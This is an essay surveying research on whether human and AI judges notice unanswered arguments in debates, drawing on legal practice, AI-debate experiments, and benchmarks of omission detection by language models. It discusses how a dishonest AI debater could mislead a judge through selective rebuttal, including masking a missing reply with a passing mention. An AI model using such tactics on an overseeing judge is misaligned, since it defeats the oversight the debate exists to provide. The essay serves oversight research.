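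### How courts treat silence

Lawyers who used to debate competitively sometimes expect courts to apply the strict rule. Garner, a legal lexicographer, asked a judge and several experienced advocates when a lawyer can safely leave a point unanswered. One of them, Jonathan Massey, had won the US National Debate Tournament in 1985. As a young lawyer he often told judges that the other side had failed to rebut an argument, but it never seemed to help. Courts would find better arguments for his opponents than they had made themselves.

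Massey eventually decided that judges behave this way because the public has an interest in correct decisions. In a common-law system, a ruling becomes a precedent and affects people who had no part in the case. A judge who accepted a bad legal argument because one lawyer forgot to answer it would impose the mistake on them too.

Silence about a fact is more dangerous than silence about the law, because courts depend on the parties much more for facts. Suppose a supplier says that it delivered goods on March 3 and that a statute entitles it to triple damages, and the customer responds to neither claim. The judge can read the statute to see whether it allows triple damages, but has no independent way to learn what happened on March 3.

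In US federal courts, Rule 56 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs summary judgment, in which a judge decides a case without a trial because the parties have no genuine dispute about the important facts. If one party fails to address the other's assertion of fact properly, Rule 56(e)(2) allows but doesn't require the court to consider that fact undisputed. This rule is narrower than the debaters' version. The court can give that party another chance to respond, and the fact is undisputed only for that motion. The court also still has to check that the undisputed facts entitle the other side to win.

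Judge Harry Edwards, of the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., made a related distinction when Garner consulted him. If one party says that the record clearly establishes an important fact and the other says nothing, the court will often call the fact "uncontested," but not necessarily "conceded." Similarly, in an AI debate, a judge who writes "conceded" when B merely said nothing about the rollback credits A with an admission that B never made.

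Edwards also notes that silence can be reasonable when the other side has the burden of proof and plainly hasn't met it. A party opposing summary judgment may then need to do little more than point that out. Likewise, if a debate judge requires A to reach 90% confidence and A's reasons, taken at full strength, reach only 80%, B can leave them all unanswered, though it is risky to rely on the judge to arrive at the same figure. The burden has to come from the question or the rules. WUDC cautions that a team can't create one merely by saying that its opponents must prove something.

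Courts can also be strict about silence. According to Garner, they routinely refuse to consider an argument that a party makes only in a footnote or first raises in its reply brief, the last written argument in an exchange. The effect of silence may also depend on how well the other side presented its own case. David Coale, a Texas lawyer and another former debate champion, gives the example of a defendant who never responds to a lawsuit. The defendant concedes the plaintiff's allegations about delivery of the legal papers, but those allegations have no legal effect unless they are "letter-perfect." Piotrowski's demand for a complete argument is similar.

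In practice, most of the advocates answer everything, at least briefly. Bryan Neal, a Dallas lawyer, thinks no argument is safe to ignore because he doubts that busy judges will reliably recognize a weak one without help. Steven Hirsch recommends framing the question so that many opposing arguments share one flaw, then attacking that flaw. When Garner pressed him for briefs in which he had left a silly argument unanswered, Hirsch searched and found none. Bob Barnes uses a sentence declaring that the other side's remaining points have no merit and deserve no response. That sentence may protect a client, but it contains no reason, so it wouldn't count as an answer under the definition used here.

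These are the opinions of a few lawyers and one judge, and other courts may be stricter. The contrast between law and fact still matters for AI debate because it depends on what the judge can check. A court can overlook a missing reply on a point of law because it can research the law itself. The judge of the outage debate can't read server logs, so nearly everything the debaters say is something the judge can't check, like the delivery on March 3.

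### Seeking the truth and scoring performance

The strict rule suits a judge who has to score performance, as long as it covers only complete arguments that the debater had a fair chance to answer. The score then depends on what the debaters did, and two judges with different opinions about the topic can reach the same result. Such a judge has to let some errors stand. In one of WSDC's examples, a team claims that the UK produced a million electric cars in a year, and the other team doesn't challenge the figure. The judge, an expert, knows that the real number is 39,000. Rejecting the argument on that basis would be a mistake in a contest, because it would credit the opponents with a rebuttal they didn't make. A judge trying to find out about car production would use the real number.

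A judge who wants the right answer should treat an unanswered argument as uncontested and then ask how well the debater supported it. Under the strict rule, the judge accepts the argument as true, which can make the final probability badly wrong. For example, A made two 15-word claims that B didn't answer. If each should get a likelihood ratio of 1.2 as a bare assertion, the claims are independent and the judge starts at even odds, the judge should end at 1.44:1 for A's answer, or 59%. If each claim would get a ratio of 5 when known to be true, a judge who accepts both as true because B ran out of words ends at 25:1, or 96%.

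The WUDC rule is closer to what this judge needs, but the judge should also be free to use outside knowledge and should give an argument more weight when the opponent's silence about it is informative. If time allows, the judge can ask B directly about the rollback before drawing any conclusion, as Rule 56 permits.

Researchers who use debate for training want both the right verdict and good debating habits, and the two can conflict. If they reward debaters under the strict rule, B will learn to answer more of A's arguments, but A will learn to make more arguments than B can answer. Rewarding the more accurate verdict avoids this, but B may then lose little by ignoring the rollback when its answer is right anyway. Researchers could instead score the verdict and the debating separately, as Michael and colleagues did when they asked for a rating of clash as well as a verdict. B could then win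 the debate because its answer is better supported and still get a low mark for never mentioning the rollback.

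## Whether human judges notice a missing reply

A judge can mark B down for ignoring the rollback only after noticing that B ignored it. Nobody seems to have tested directly whether judges notice, by removing one reply from a debate and asking people what is missing. Some researchers have reread misjudged debates and recorded what went wrong. Psychologists have also shown people a politician answering a different question from the one the moderator asked. Many listeners couldn't recall the moderator's question afterwards, but listeners did much better when something directed their attention to it.

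### The New York University debates

The 84% accuracy that Michael and colleagues found with human debaters comes from 154 debates in 2023. The researchers then read the debates with wrong verdicts and tagged each one with every cause that seemed to have contributed. They call the debater who argues for the right answer the honest debater. They published only percentages, but these all fit a total of 24 wrong debates. The tags most relevant here are:

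| Cause | Share of wrong debates | Number |
|---|---|---|
| The honest debater used the evidence poorly | 46% | 11 |
| Inattentiveness: the judge missed a clear argument by the honest debater | 38% | 9 |
| The judge ended the debate after one round | 25% | 6 |
| Lack of clash: the honest debater did not respond to the other debater | 21% | 5 |

The figure for missing replies is therefore based on five debates. With a sample this small, the underlying share could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 42%.

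Inattentiveness may matter more for selective rebuttal, because a judge who missed the rollback argument can't notice that B failed to answer it. But the tag doesn't record whether the dishonest debater had answered the argument the judge missed, so some of those nine debates may not involve a missing reply.

In the six debates that ended after one round, the judges had read only the opening statements, so every argument was still unanswered. Michael and colleagues suspect that both the small scoring penalty and the effort of judging another round deterred the judges from continuing.

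These judges were probably better than most people at noticing a dropped argument. Of the 19 participants, who took turns as debaters and judges, 12 belonged to the university's debate team and had at least a year of competitive experience. The judges' screen didn't help much with this, though, because it listed the debaters' quotations beside the transcript in the order they appear in the story, which made the plot easier to follow but didn't show which arguments each debater had answered.

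In one published transcript, the judge did notice a missing reply. The question was why Pashkov, a Russian spy in a science-fiction story, sold small arms to some Cubans. Debater A said he wanted scapegoats, and B said he wanted the Cubans to cause trouble for the Americans. A quoted a passage in which Pashkov leaves an invoice, stolen from the Cubans, in a stolen car. The judge remarked that "B hasn't contested any of it" and went from 60% to 99% confidence in A's answer, which was correct.

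The judge was partly responsible for B's silence about the invoice. Just before, the judge had asked B for a long quotation and called it the only evidence that mattered at that point, so B spent the whole next turn copying out as much of it as the limit allowed. B may have had no answer to the invoice, but the transcript doesn't show that.

Michael and colleagues also ran 87 debates between copies of GPT-4. Judges rated clash at 1.6 out of 5 for GPT-4 and 2.5 for the human debaters, a difference far too large to be due to chance. So judges can at least recognize, when asked in a questionnaire, that debaters are talking past each other. But they filled in the questionnaire after learning the right answer, which may have influenced their ratings. A rating for the whole debate also doesn't show whether the judge could have named a particular unanswered argument.

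GPT-4 scored low partly because of its instructions. According to its prompt, debaters could challenge, concede or ignore objections, and an opponent might keep raising important ones that went unanswered. The model is also more than three years old, so its score is weak evidence of how current models debate.

It is also unclear whether the lack of clash misled the judges. They were right in 78% of the GPT-4 debates, which is not significantly worse than the 84% in human debates. GPT-4 also quoted less than half as much of the story as the human debaters did, which alone could explain any drop in accuracy.

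### Judges of GPT-4 Turbo debates

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) provides a larger set of errors, from the same kind of question about short stories. The debaters were copies of GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4. For each turn, the model wrote 16 drafts and a second copy picked the most persuasive. Debates lasted three rounds, and in each round both debaters wrote at the same time, using up to 150 words. The researchers hired 30 judges and kept 21, based on how often they agreed with the others and how well they explained their decisions.

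The 21 judges made 953 judgments across debates and consultancies, and 161 were wrong. They erred in 12% of debates and 22% of consultancies, which implies about 57 misjudged debates. Khan and colleagues tagged 26% of these (about 15) with lack of clash and 25% (about 14) with inattentiveness. They tagged far more, 67%, with poor choice of quotations by the debater with the right answer.

Michael and colleagues define lack of clash as the honest debater not responding. Khan and colleagues define it more broadly, as the debater not responding adequately, which also covers bad replies. So probably fewer than 15 of these debates had an argument that got no reply at all.

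Some judges could comment after each round, so they could demand an answer if they noticed that a debater had skipped something. Yet judges were equally accurate whether or not they could comment, which surprised Khan and colleagues. Perhaps judges seldom noticed the gaps that mattered, or they asked about them and got unhelpful answers. In about three of the debates that were judged wrongly, the debater with the right answer failed to address a question from the judge.

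More rounds would give debaters more chances to answer each other, but Khan and colleagues tested longer debates only with AI judges. In debates of up to six rounds, these judges were most accurate after one or two. The weaker judge, GPT-3.5 Turbo, became significantly less accurate after the second round, while GPT-4 Turbo stayed about as accurate throughout. The researchers suspect that debaters with the right answer were choosing poor quotations, which would leave them with little to add in later rounds. Human judges might do better with extra rounds, or they might lose track sooner.

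Sixteen of the human judges answered a questionnaire partway through the project. Seven thought more than three rounds would be useful, and none said they usually made up their minds after the first. Thirteen said they relied mostly on quotations. This is sensible when debaters may be lying, since software had checked the quotations against the story. But a judge who mainly compares quotations could easily overlook an unanswered argument that has no quotation.

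Combining several judges' decisions should make lapses of attention easier to correct if the judges miss different things, but it won't help if they all overlook the same missing reply. When Khan and colleagues combined up to six judgments on the same question, accuracy in debates rose from 88% to between 95% and 98%, depending on the method. They don't know whether this cancelled out the judges' mistakes or the debaters'.

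### What the error tables leave out

The two tags overlap, and either can appear in a debate that the judge got wrong mainly for another reason. Adding them together therefore doesn't show that silence or inattention caused half of the errors.

The researchers didn't tag the debates that judges got right. Without those, nobody can tell whether missing replies make errors more likely. The New York University study had 130 correct verdicts, and two invented possibilities show how much depends on them:

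| Correct debates that lacked clash | Error rate with lack of clash | Error rate in other debates |
|---|---|---|
| 27 of 130 | 5 of 32, or 16% | 19 of 122, or 16% |
| 5 of 130 | 5 of 10, or 50% | 19 of 144, or 13% |

The published figures are compatible with both cases, even though lack of clash is unrelated to error in the first and is associated with nearly four times the error rate in the second.

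The tag also records silence only by the debater who was right, while the main worry about selective rebuttal is that a debater who is wrong will win by skipping the strongest arguments. Neither study reports how many debates had a dishonest debater who ignored a strong argument and a judge who didn't notice, though some of these debates may be among those tagged for inattentiveness.

Some of the errors tagged with lack of clash may have happened because the judge noticed the missing reply and took the honest debater's silence about a false argument as a sign that the argument was sound. The same tag would apply if the judge believed the false argument and never thought about the missing reply.

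Michael and colleagues think judges take a missing reply into account. Human consultants quoted an average of 402 characters of new text per round, while the two human debaters together quoted 362. They suggest that debaters need less proof because a claim becomes more credible when an opponent can't refute it. Michael and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and consultants may have quoted more for other reasons, such as constant demands from suspicious judges.

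### Evidence that never reaches the judge

Consultancy produces a different kind of omission. The most common error was that judges couldn't get the consultant to reveal the evidence for the other answer. This contributed to 13 of the 25 wrong consultancies (52%) in the New York University study and about 77 (74%) in the study by Khan and colleagues.

A different judge discussed the Pashkov question with a consultant who was arguing for the wrong answer. The judge asked what a dishonest debater would say for the other side. The consultant mentioned that the Cubans were later caught with weapons, but never mentioned that Pashkov had left their invoice in the stolen car. The judge suspected that the consultant might be hiding evidence, but still chose the wrong answer with 60% confidence.

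Suspicion didn't help much because the judge couldn't tell what was missing. An honest consultant also presents little evidence for the other side, because there may be none. In the debate, A put the invoice into the transcript, so the judge only had to check whether B had addressed it.

### Speakers who answer a different question

In *The Artful Dodger* (2011), Rogers and Norton studied whether listeners notice when a speaker dodges a question. In their first experiment, 333 people watched a four-minute clip of a mock political debate. The moderator asked one speaker about either universal health care or illegal drug use, and the speaker gave the same answer about health care in both versions. Afterwards, listeners had to pick the question from four options: education, health care, the drug problem or the War on Terror.

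When the moderator had asked about drugs, only 39% of listeners with no special instructions remembered this. Many thought that the question had been about health care. Three more experiments used the same answer:

| Listeners who heard the drug question | Share who recalled it |
|---|---|
| Experiment 1, no special instructions | 39% |
| Experiment 1, told to consider how they felt about the speakers | 25% |
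| Experiment 1, told to watch for whether the speakers answered | 69% |
| Experiment 2, sound only | 54% |
| Experiment 3, video | 67% |
| Experiment 4, question not on screen during the answer | 39% |
| Experiment 4, question on screen during the answer | 88% |

When the speaker answered the question the moderator had asked, at least 78% of listeners recalled the question in every version for which Rogers and Norton give a figure. The rates in the table probably overstate recall, since listeners who had forgotten the question had a one-in-four chance of guessing right. If they all guessed at random, a score of 39% would mean that only 19% remembered.

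The 39% figure appears twice, but the rate varies. The third experiment used the same videos as the first and found 67%. The subject of the question also matters. In the second experiment, another group heard the health-care answer in reply to a question about the War on Terror, and 70% of them recalled the question. A separate group had rated the War on Terror as much less similar to health care than the drug problem was.

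In the second experiment, listeners didn't rate the speaker significantly lower when he dodged a question similar to the one he answered. They rated how trustworthy, likable, honest and capable he was on a scale from 1 to 6. He averaged 3.46 when he answered the question he was asked, 3.28 when he dodged the similar question, about drugs, and 2.75 when he dodged one about terrorism. In the third experiment, he scored lower when he answered the question he was asked with pauses and "um"s (2.78) than when he fluently answered a different one (3.24).

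Even listeners who remembered the drug question didn't seem to hold the dodge against him. Listeners' ratings had almost no correlation with whether they remembered the question (0.08), whereas with the terrorism question the correlation was −0.49. So a debate judge might remember that A raised the rollback, see B talk about something related, and think no less of B's reply.

### Where attention goes

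Rogers and Norton attribute their results to limited attention. Listeners automatically consider whether they like and trust a new speaker, which leaves less attention for checking whether the answer fits the question. They also assume, as the philosopher Paul Grice proposed, that speakers are cooperating and will say something relevant. An answer on a similar topic seems relevant enough to satisfy that assumption, unlike one on a very different topic.

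The first experiment gives this explanation some support. Listeners told to think about their feelings toward the speakers did about as badly as those given no instructions, as one would expect if people think about those feelings anyway. Rogers and Norton say the explanation needs more research. They also mention that memory may play a role, since people may reconstruct the question from the answer they have just heard.

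The experiments measured whether listeners remembered the question, which isn't quite the same as noticing a dodge. Nobody asked listeners whether the speaker had answered it. The researchers also told the group watching for dodges that they would later have to say what the questions were, so some of the rise from 39% to 69% may come from people memorizing the questions. In the fourth experiment, the on-screen text would help people remember the question even if they never compared it with the answer.

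No one seems to have published a direct replication. Fradera (2017), in *Politicians*, describes related experiments by David Clementson of Ohio State University. Clementson made videos of a reporter interviewing an actor who played a politician. Viewers trusted the politician less when he dodged a question, either by changing the topic or with a curt "no comment," both in a group of 200 students and in another of 200 US citizens. So viewers do notice some dodges and hold them against the speaker. A change of topic may be easier to spot when the topics overlap less than drugs and health care do.

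People can also see evasions that aren't there. Ohio State News' *No, presidential candidates don't usually dodge tough questions* (2016) describes a study of 14 US presidential debates from 1996 to 2012. Candidates accused their rivals of evasion 54 times, but the rivals had evaded in some form in at most 35% of those cases, or about 19. A neutral judge would probably do better, since candidates have an obvious motive to accuse their rivals. But a judge who is looking for missing replies could still mistake an implicit reply for a missing one, and Rogers and Norton's measure of recall can't show how often this would happen.

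### How far this applies to written debates

A person reading a transcript can go back and check. Before the main experiments, Rogers and Norton gave 48 people the health-care answer in writing and asked which of the four questions it fitted best, and 94% chose health care. The mismatch is therefore easy to see for someone who has time to look for it. But those readers had one short answer and a list of possible questions, while a debate judge has to pick each argument out of a longer text and then search for a reply.

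Selective rebuttal is also in some ways harder to spot than a dodge. The politician said nothing about drugs, but B does answer one of A's arguments, so a judge who asks only whether B responded to A will correctly conclude that B did. To notice what B left out, the judge has to remember that A gave three reasons and check each one.

Judges may pay less attention to whether they like a debater when they only read the debater's words on a screen. Style still had some influence in the New York University debates, where Michael and colleagues attributed three of the 24 wrong verdicts partly to superficial behavior by the debaters, and two to rhetoric.

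In 2026, Liu and colleagues tested whether 369 people noticed manipulative rhetoric in written debates. Each person read a six-turn AI debate about who had committed a crime in a detective story. In most debates, one side used a technique such as jargon, unnecessary length, or a straw man or other fallacy. Readers had to open the turns in order and spend a minimum time on each, so they couldn't skim. The techniques moved verdicts toward the side that used them by 8.6 percentage points.

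After giving their verdicts, participants answered questions about bias in the debate. Only 30% identified the side that had used a technique, and 11% identified the technique. Those who identified the side had ruled for it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Noticing the bias may have protected them from it, or people who already distrusted a side may have been more likely to call it biased. The study used only manipulations that had changed the verdict of at least one AI judge, so the techniques were probably more effective than average.

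None of this involved a missing reply, but it shows that people can read an argument carelessly even with the text in front of them. Liu and colleagues suggest asking judges to assess the responses to counterarguments before they decide, though they haven't tested this. Their suggestion resembles the instruction to watch for dodges.

Their debates also provide weak evidence about how judges treat unanswered closing speeches. The second speaker's rebuttal came last, so the first speaker could never answer it. Judges still chose the first speaker about 60% of the time, whichever side was correct. They were right 63% of the time when the correct side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. If judges gave full credit to whatever nobody had rebutted, the second speaker should have had an advantage. But with only four stories, the first speaker may just have had the better material.

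Based on their fourth experiment, Rogers and Norton recommend in *The Jury Expert* that lawyers write a key question on a board while a witness answers it. Lawyers had told them that they hesitate to repeat a question because jurors may think they are being aggressive. The equivalent for the outage debate would be to keep A's three arguments on the screen next to B's reply.

The wording of the argument on the judge's screen would matter. Television networks sometimes summarize a question as "the economy," and Rogers and Norton expect this to help a speaker who answers a different economic question. If the judge's screen shows only "evidence about the change," B's remark about the engineer will seem to cover it. Showing "Rolling the change back ended the outage" would make it much easier to see that B hasn't answered that point.

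### Withholding replies from human judges

The experiment in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) comes closest to removing replies from a debate. Professional writers had written an argument for each of two answers to a question about a story, and others wrote a counterargument to each. The researchers told the second group to respond to the argument itself, not just argue for the other answer.

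Judges gave one verdict after reading the two arguments and another after also reading the counterarguments. They could look at the story for a limited time and could abstain. The researchers first rewarded them for abstaining when less than 60% sure, and later raised this to 75%. For comparison, the judges also answered questions with the quoted passages but no arguments:

| Condition | Correct at first verdict | Correct at second verdict |
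|---|---|---|
| Arguments, 60% threshold | 72.8% | 72.2% |
| No arguments, 60% threshold | 74.8% | 74.8% |
| Arguments, 75% threshold | 60.6% | 64.7% |
| No arguments, 75% threshold | 63.3% | 66.7% |

The counterarguments made no significant difference. Under the stricter threshold, correct answers rose by about four points after judges read the counterarguments, but also rose by about three points when judges read no arguments. More quotations and more time with the story could account for both increases.

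This could mean that judges hardly notice whether an argument has a reply. But the judges could also consult the story, so they may have paid little attention to the arguments, as Michael and colleagues suspect. The judges were also a select group, the better half of 32 people who had taken part in a trial. The experiment withheld both sides' replies, so neither debater looked evasive, and judges knew they were seeing only the first half of an exchange.

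Later studies with human judges, including those by Rahman and colleagues and Carro and colleagues, compared accuracy before and after a debate, which doesn't isolate the effect of any single reply. To isolate that effect, researchers could take a debate in which B answers all of A's arguments and delete B's answer to A's point about the rollback. They would add the same number of words to B's attack on the engineer so that judges couldn't detect the deletion from the length. One group of judges would read the original and another the altered version.

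Both groups would give a probability for each answer, then list any arguments that B had not answered. The lists from the altered version would show how many judges noticed the missing reply, and those from the original would show how many reported one that wasn't missing. Comparing the probabilities would show whether judges who noticed the missing reply changed their verdict because of it. Rogers and Norton's results give some reason to doubt that they would.

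## Whether model judges notice a missing reply

A model judge has the whole transcript when it gives a verdict, so it doesn't have to remember A's rollback argument while B talks about something else. That removes one reason people miss dropped arguments. But the judge can still miss this one, because nothing in B's turn marks where a reply should be, and B's paragraph about the engineer reads as smoothly as it would if A had made no other argument. To notice the omission, the judge has to search B's turn for an answer to the rollback argument and find none.

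Language models have been surprisingly bad at comparisons like this, even in much simpler texts than debates.

### Finding deleted lines

In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) gave models a document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines removed, and asked which lines were missing, a task that a short conventional program could do perfectly. The documents were poems, sequences of numbers, and code changes from GitHub.

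They scored the answers by F1, which combines recall (the share of missing lines that the model listed) with precision (the share of listed lines that really were missing):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

This scoring penalizes indiscriminate answers. A model that copied out a whole poem would have perfect recall but only 10% precision, for a score of 18%.

Fourteen models took the test. The leaderboard on AbsenceBench's *Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing*, the benchmark's website, lists only those 14, but *Croissant Tasks* (2026) reran the test with a newer model, Claude 4 Sonnet. It used two versions of the test code, one written directly from the original paper and one written from a structured description of it:

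| Model | Poems | Numbers | Code changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 87.3% | 95.4% | 30.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 72.7% | 96.0% | 40.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.3% | 57.5% | 36.2% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 4.9% | 21.9% | 17.3% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, code from paper | 98.6% | 100% | 44.7% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, code from description | 98.6% | 100% | 23.4% |

Claude 4 Sonnet nearly solved the poems and numbers but not the code changes. The difference between 44.7% and 23.4% comes from the test code, so small differences between models in that column mean little. Much stronger models now exist and may well do better.

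Fu and colleagues also gave three models the reverse task of finding lines from Harry Potter inserted into the poems and code changes. The models scored about 99.5% on poems and at least 86.2% on code. When the same models had to find deleted lines, they scored between 30% and 74% on poems and between 29% and 36% on code. The models could evidently handle texts of this length, but had much more trouble finding deleted lines than inserted ones.

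Fu and colleagues suspect that the cause is attention, the mechanism by which these models use earlier text. At each position, the model computes a query, compares it with the key of every position it can see, and draws mostly on the positions whose keys match. A deleted line has no position in the edited copy, so it has no key there to match. The line still has a key in the original, but the model must detect that it has no counterpart in the copy.

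To test this, they put the words "missing line" wherever they had deleted something. Average scores rose from 66.9% to 83.3% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet without reasoning, from 35.5% to 52.1% for GPT-4.1-mini, and from 40.2% to 62.1% for Llama 4 Maverick. A row of underscores also helped, though less. These results fit the attention explanation but don't prove it, because a marker also shows how many lines are missing and where.

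Letting models reason before answering raised scores by only 7.9% on average and added about 8,000 tokens (word fragments) of reasoning, more than the documents contained. Models also did worse when fewer lines were missing, at least on poems and numbers. This could be a problem in debate, where B may have answered every argument but one. But part of the effect may be arithmetic, because a model that wrongly lists the same share of intact lines each time will have lower precision when fewer lines are missing.

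The benchmark tests only literal deletion. In a debate, B may never have written a reply to the rollback argument, so no complete version exists for comparison. The judge has to decide whether anything B wrote answers the argument, and it can't do that just by matching words.

A similar asymmetry appears when models review lists of acceptable answers. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, planted errors in answer keys and found that models detected wrongly included answers six to seven times as often as missing ones. After subtracting false alarms on correct keys, the detection rates were 0.30 for wrong answers and 0.09 for missing ones, and the second rate could plausibly be zero. Chen and colleagues point out that a reviewer can challenge a wrong answer because it is written down, but has to think of a missing one. A debate judge has an easier job in this respect,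 because A has already written down the arguments that B should have answered.

### Omissions in clinical notes

A study of medical records comes closer to a debate judge's task. Many doctors use AI scribes, which draft a clinical note from a recorded consultation, and a second model often checks the note against the transcript. Three published audits found that omissions made up 54% to 86% of scribes' errors, so a judge that can't detect omissions will miss most errors.

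Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested such judges. They used models to list the facts established in each consultation, and repaired the note until it recorded them. Then they made copies of the repaired notes and put a single error in each. In 293 copies they removed a fact, such as the patient's allergy to the antibiotic clindamycin. In another 202 they added or altered something. They paired each copy with the same note without the error.

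The judge scored the flawed copy and its twin separately, without seeing them side by side. The paired score is

P(flawed copy scores lower) + ½ × P(tie)

A judge that can't tell the two copies apart gets 0.50, and a perfect judge gets 1. The best of the main designs scored the copy with an omission lower in 43% of pairs and tied in 41%. Ties count as half, so it gets 0.43 + 0.205, or about 0.63.

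Fox and colleagues tried eight designs, which combined three choices. The judge either checked only whether the transcript supported the note or also checked whether anything important was missing. It either answered yes or no or gave a score from 0 to 10, and it judged each note either once or eight times. Paired scores ranged from 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered content and from 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions. The design that scored exactly 0.50 on omissions checked only for support and gave one yes-or-no answer.

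Even 0.63 overstates how useful these judges would be, because in practice there is no clean version of the same note to compare against. When judging single notes, the yes-or-no judges that looked for missing content flagged 40% to 42% of the notes with omissions, but also 32% of the clean ones. The best scoring design flagged 8.3% of the notes with omissions and 6.5% of the clean ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

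For the best design, Fox and colleagues also broke down the omissions by how serious they were and by how much of the fact survived elsewhere in the note:

| Omission | Paired score |
|---|---|
| Critical fact | 0.683 |
| Supporting fact | 0.586 |
| Peripheral fact | 0.568 |
| No trace left | 0.690 |
| Fragment left | 0.607 |
| Full restatement left | 0.526 |

The judge did somewhat better when the missing fact mattered more, but whether the note still mentioned the fact elsewhere had a larger effect. If a doctor's finding disappeared from the examination section but the note still cited it in the diagnosis, the judge was close to guessing. Such a note can still be deficient, because in 55 of 61 cases the remaining mention was under a different heading, where a reader who checked only the relevant section would miss it.

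These results come from one family of GPT models, answering without reasoning first. A Gemini model showed the same asymmetry when two of the designs were rerun, with paired scores of 0.95 and 0.96 for added or altered content and 0.55 and 0.68 for omissions. In one rerun, it did detect some omissions in single notes, flagging about 20% of the flawed notes and no more than 4% of the clean ones.

People may not have this particular weakness. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught omissions about as often as other errors, roughly a quarter to a third of each. The comparison is only suggestive because the task was different, and the physicians missed most errors of both kinds.

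### Listing the facts before checking the note

Fox and colleagues first tried the obvious remedies. Deleting the line "omissions are NOT errors" from one judge's prompt didn't help. Adding an instruction to report omissions raised detection from 13.1% to 25.6%, with false alarms steady at 12.1%, but the judge still missed about three-quarters of the omissions. Repeated judgments helped only slightly. A program that automatically rewrote prompts produced no gain on new notes, at least when the judges had no room to reason.

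Dividing the task between two model calls worked better. The first listed the important facts in the transcript without seeing the note. The second then decided, for each fact, whether the note contained it. This replaces the open question "Is anything missing?" with specific questions such as "Does the note record the clindamycin allergy?"

Fox and colleagues compared this with other procedures on 131 omissions that they had kept out of the prompt searches:

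| Procedure | Paired score on omissions |
|---|---|
| One overall score | 0.570 |
| One overall score, with a list of facts | 0.634 |
| One overall score, with reasoning | 0.670 |
| One overall score, with the list and reasoning | 0.699 |
| A separate verdict on each fact | 0.786 |

A list alone accounted for about a third of the improvement from 0.570 to 0.786, and separate verdicts accounted for the rest. The figure with the list comes from a single run. Reasoning also helped, but it helped more with added or altered content, so the asymmetry grew.

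The judge also has to combine the separate verdicts into a decision about the whole note. Averaging them works badly because one omission from a note that should contain about 38 facts lowers the share covered by less than three percentage points, and that share varies by about as much among complete notes. Fox and colleagues instead flagged a note if any critical fact was absent. On the same verdicts, with a false alarm rate of 2.1% for both methods, this rule caught 20.6% of the omissions, while averaging caught 7.6%.

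On the full set, the rule caught 24.6% of omissions with 2.7% false alarms. A single prompt that told the judge to list the facts and then check them caught 36.9% with 6.2% false alarms. The prompt-rewriting program had produced this prompt earlier, but it worked well only once the judge had room to reason. The single prompt cost about $0.05 a note, compared with $0.45 for the separate calls. However, it returned only a score, while the separate calls identified the missing fact.

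Both methods still missed most omissions, and they did worst when a full restatement remained. The rule caught none of those 57 cases, and the single prompt caught four. The method of separate calls was also worse than the ordinary judges at detecting added or altered content, with a paired score of 0.66. A note with an invented fact can still contain every real one, so a complete check would need a second judge to look for invented facts.

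The result may be partly circular, since Fox and colleagues built the test by listing facts and then found that listing facts works. They answer that a cruder method with its own prompts and its own list of facts scored 0.80 on the same omissions. A physician also reviewed ten notes on which the separate calls and the best ordinary judge disagreed, without being told which verdict came from which, and sided with the separate calls every time. But the physician was one of the researchers, who work at Composo, a company that sells evaluation tools. No outside clinician has confirmed the omission labels.

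The detection rates didn't carry over to notes from commercial scribes. There, the rule flagged 51.7% of notes with a verified omission, but also 22.4% of notes that a panel of models had cleared. The single prompt flagged 85.1% and 44.2%, respectively. Some of those apparent false alarms may be real omissions that the panel missed. After Fox and colleagues set a stricter threshold for the single prompt, it flagged 32.2% of the notes with omissions and 5.2% of the cleared notes.

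### What carries over to debates

A judge could use the same procedure on the outage debate by listing A's three arguments before reading B's turn, then asking of each one whether B answered it. The procedure should work better here than on clinical notes in at least one respect, because there is less to check. Suppose the judge wrongly reports 1% of the items it checks as missing, and its errors are independent. For a complete note with 38 facts, the chance of at least one false alarm is

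1 − 0.99³⁸ ≈ 32%

For a speech that answers all three of A's arguments, it is only about 3%.

But each check is harder in a debate, because a reply has to give the judge a reason to discount the argument, while a note only has to state the fact in some form. B's remark about the slow clock, for example, answered the rollback argument without mentioning it, so a judge that searched B's turn for the word "rollback" would wrongly report a missing reply.

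The opposite mistake, thinking a missing reply is there, may be more dangerous. B could write, "A makes much of the rollback and the timing, but all this rests on an engineer's vague memory." This mentions both arguments without answering either. In clinical notes, nearly every method missed an omission when a restatement of the omitted fact survived. If a passing mention has the same effect in a debate, B could conceal a missing reply with about ten words. The clinical results don't show how often this would work, because the restated fact was still in the note, whereas B's mention isn't an answer.

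Deciding which gaps matter may also be harder. The rule that worked best depended on grading each fact as critical, supporting or peripheral. Two models that graded the facts without written criteria barely agreed (a kappa of 0.18, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance). With written criteria, two graders reached 0.66. General criteria won't help a judge who knows too little about servers to see how much the rollback matters.

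The judges in the clinical study also had only one task, finding faults in a note, whereas a debate judge has to pick the better-supported answer and may not look for missing replies unless told to. Some judge prompts, such as the one in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, include an instruction to note dropped arguments. The clinical results suggest that such an instruction would help a little, but less than a separate question about each argument.

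Unlike clinical notes, a debate lets one side point out what the other left out. A can write, "B never answered the rollback." Like the marker in AbsenceBench, this gives the judge something to check and shows it where to look. A needs a turn after B to do this, and the accusation might be false. Still, a judge that overlooks gaps on its own may be able to confirm one that A has pointed out.

### Models that assess arguments

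There is less evidence about model judges of actual debates. *Debatable Intelligence* (2025) compared model ratings with human ratings of 631 debate speeches. The models gave lower scores than people did but tended to rank the speeches in a similar order, which is somewhat encouraging for using models to assess a speech's overall quality. But these were opening speeches, which had no opponent's arguments to answer, so a judge could do well on this test without checking for a reply.

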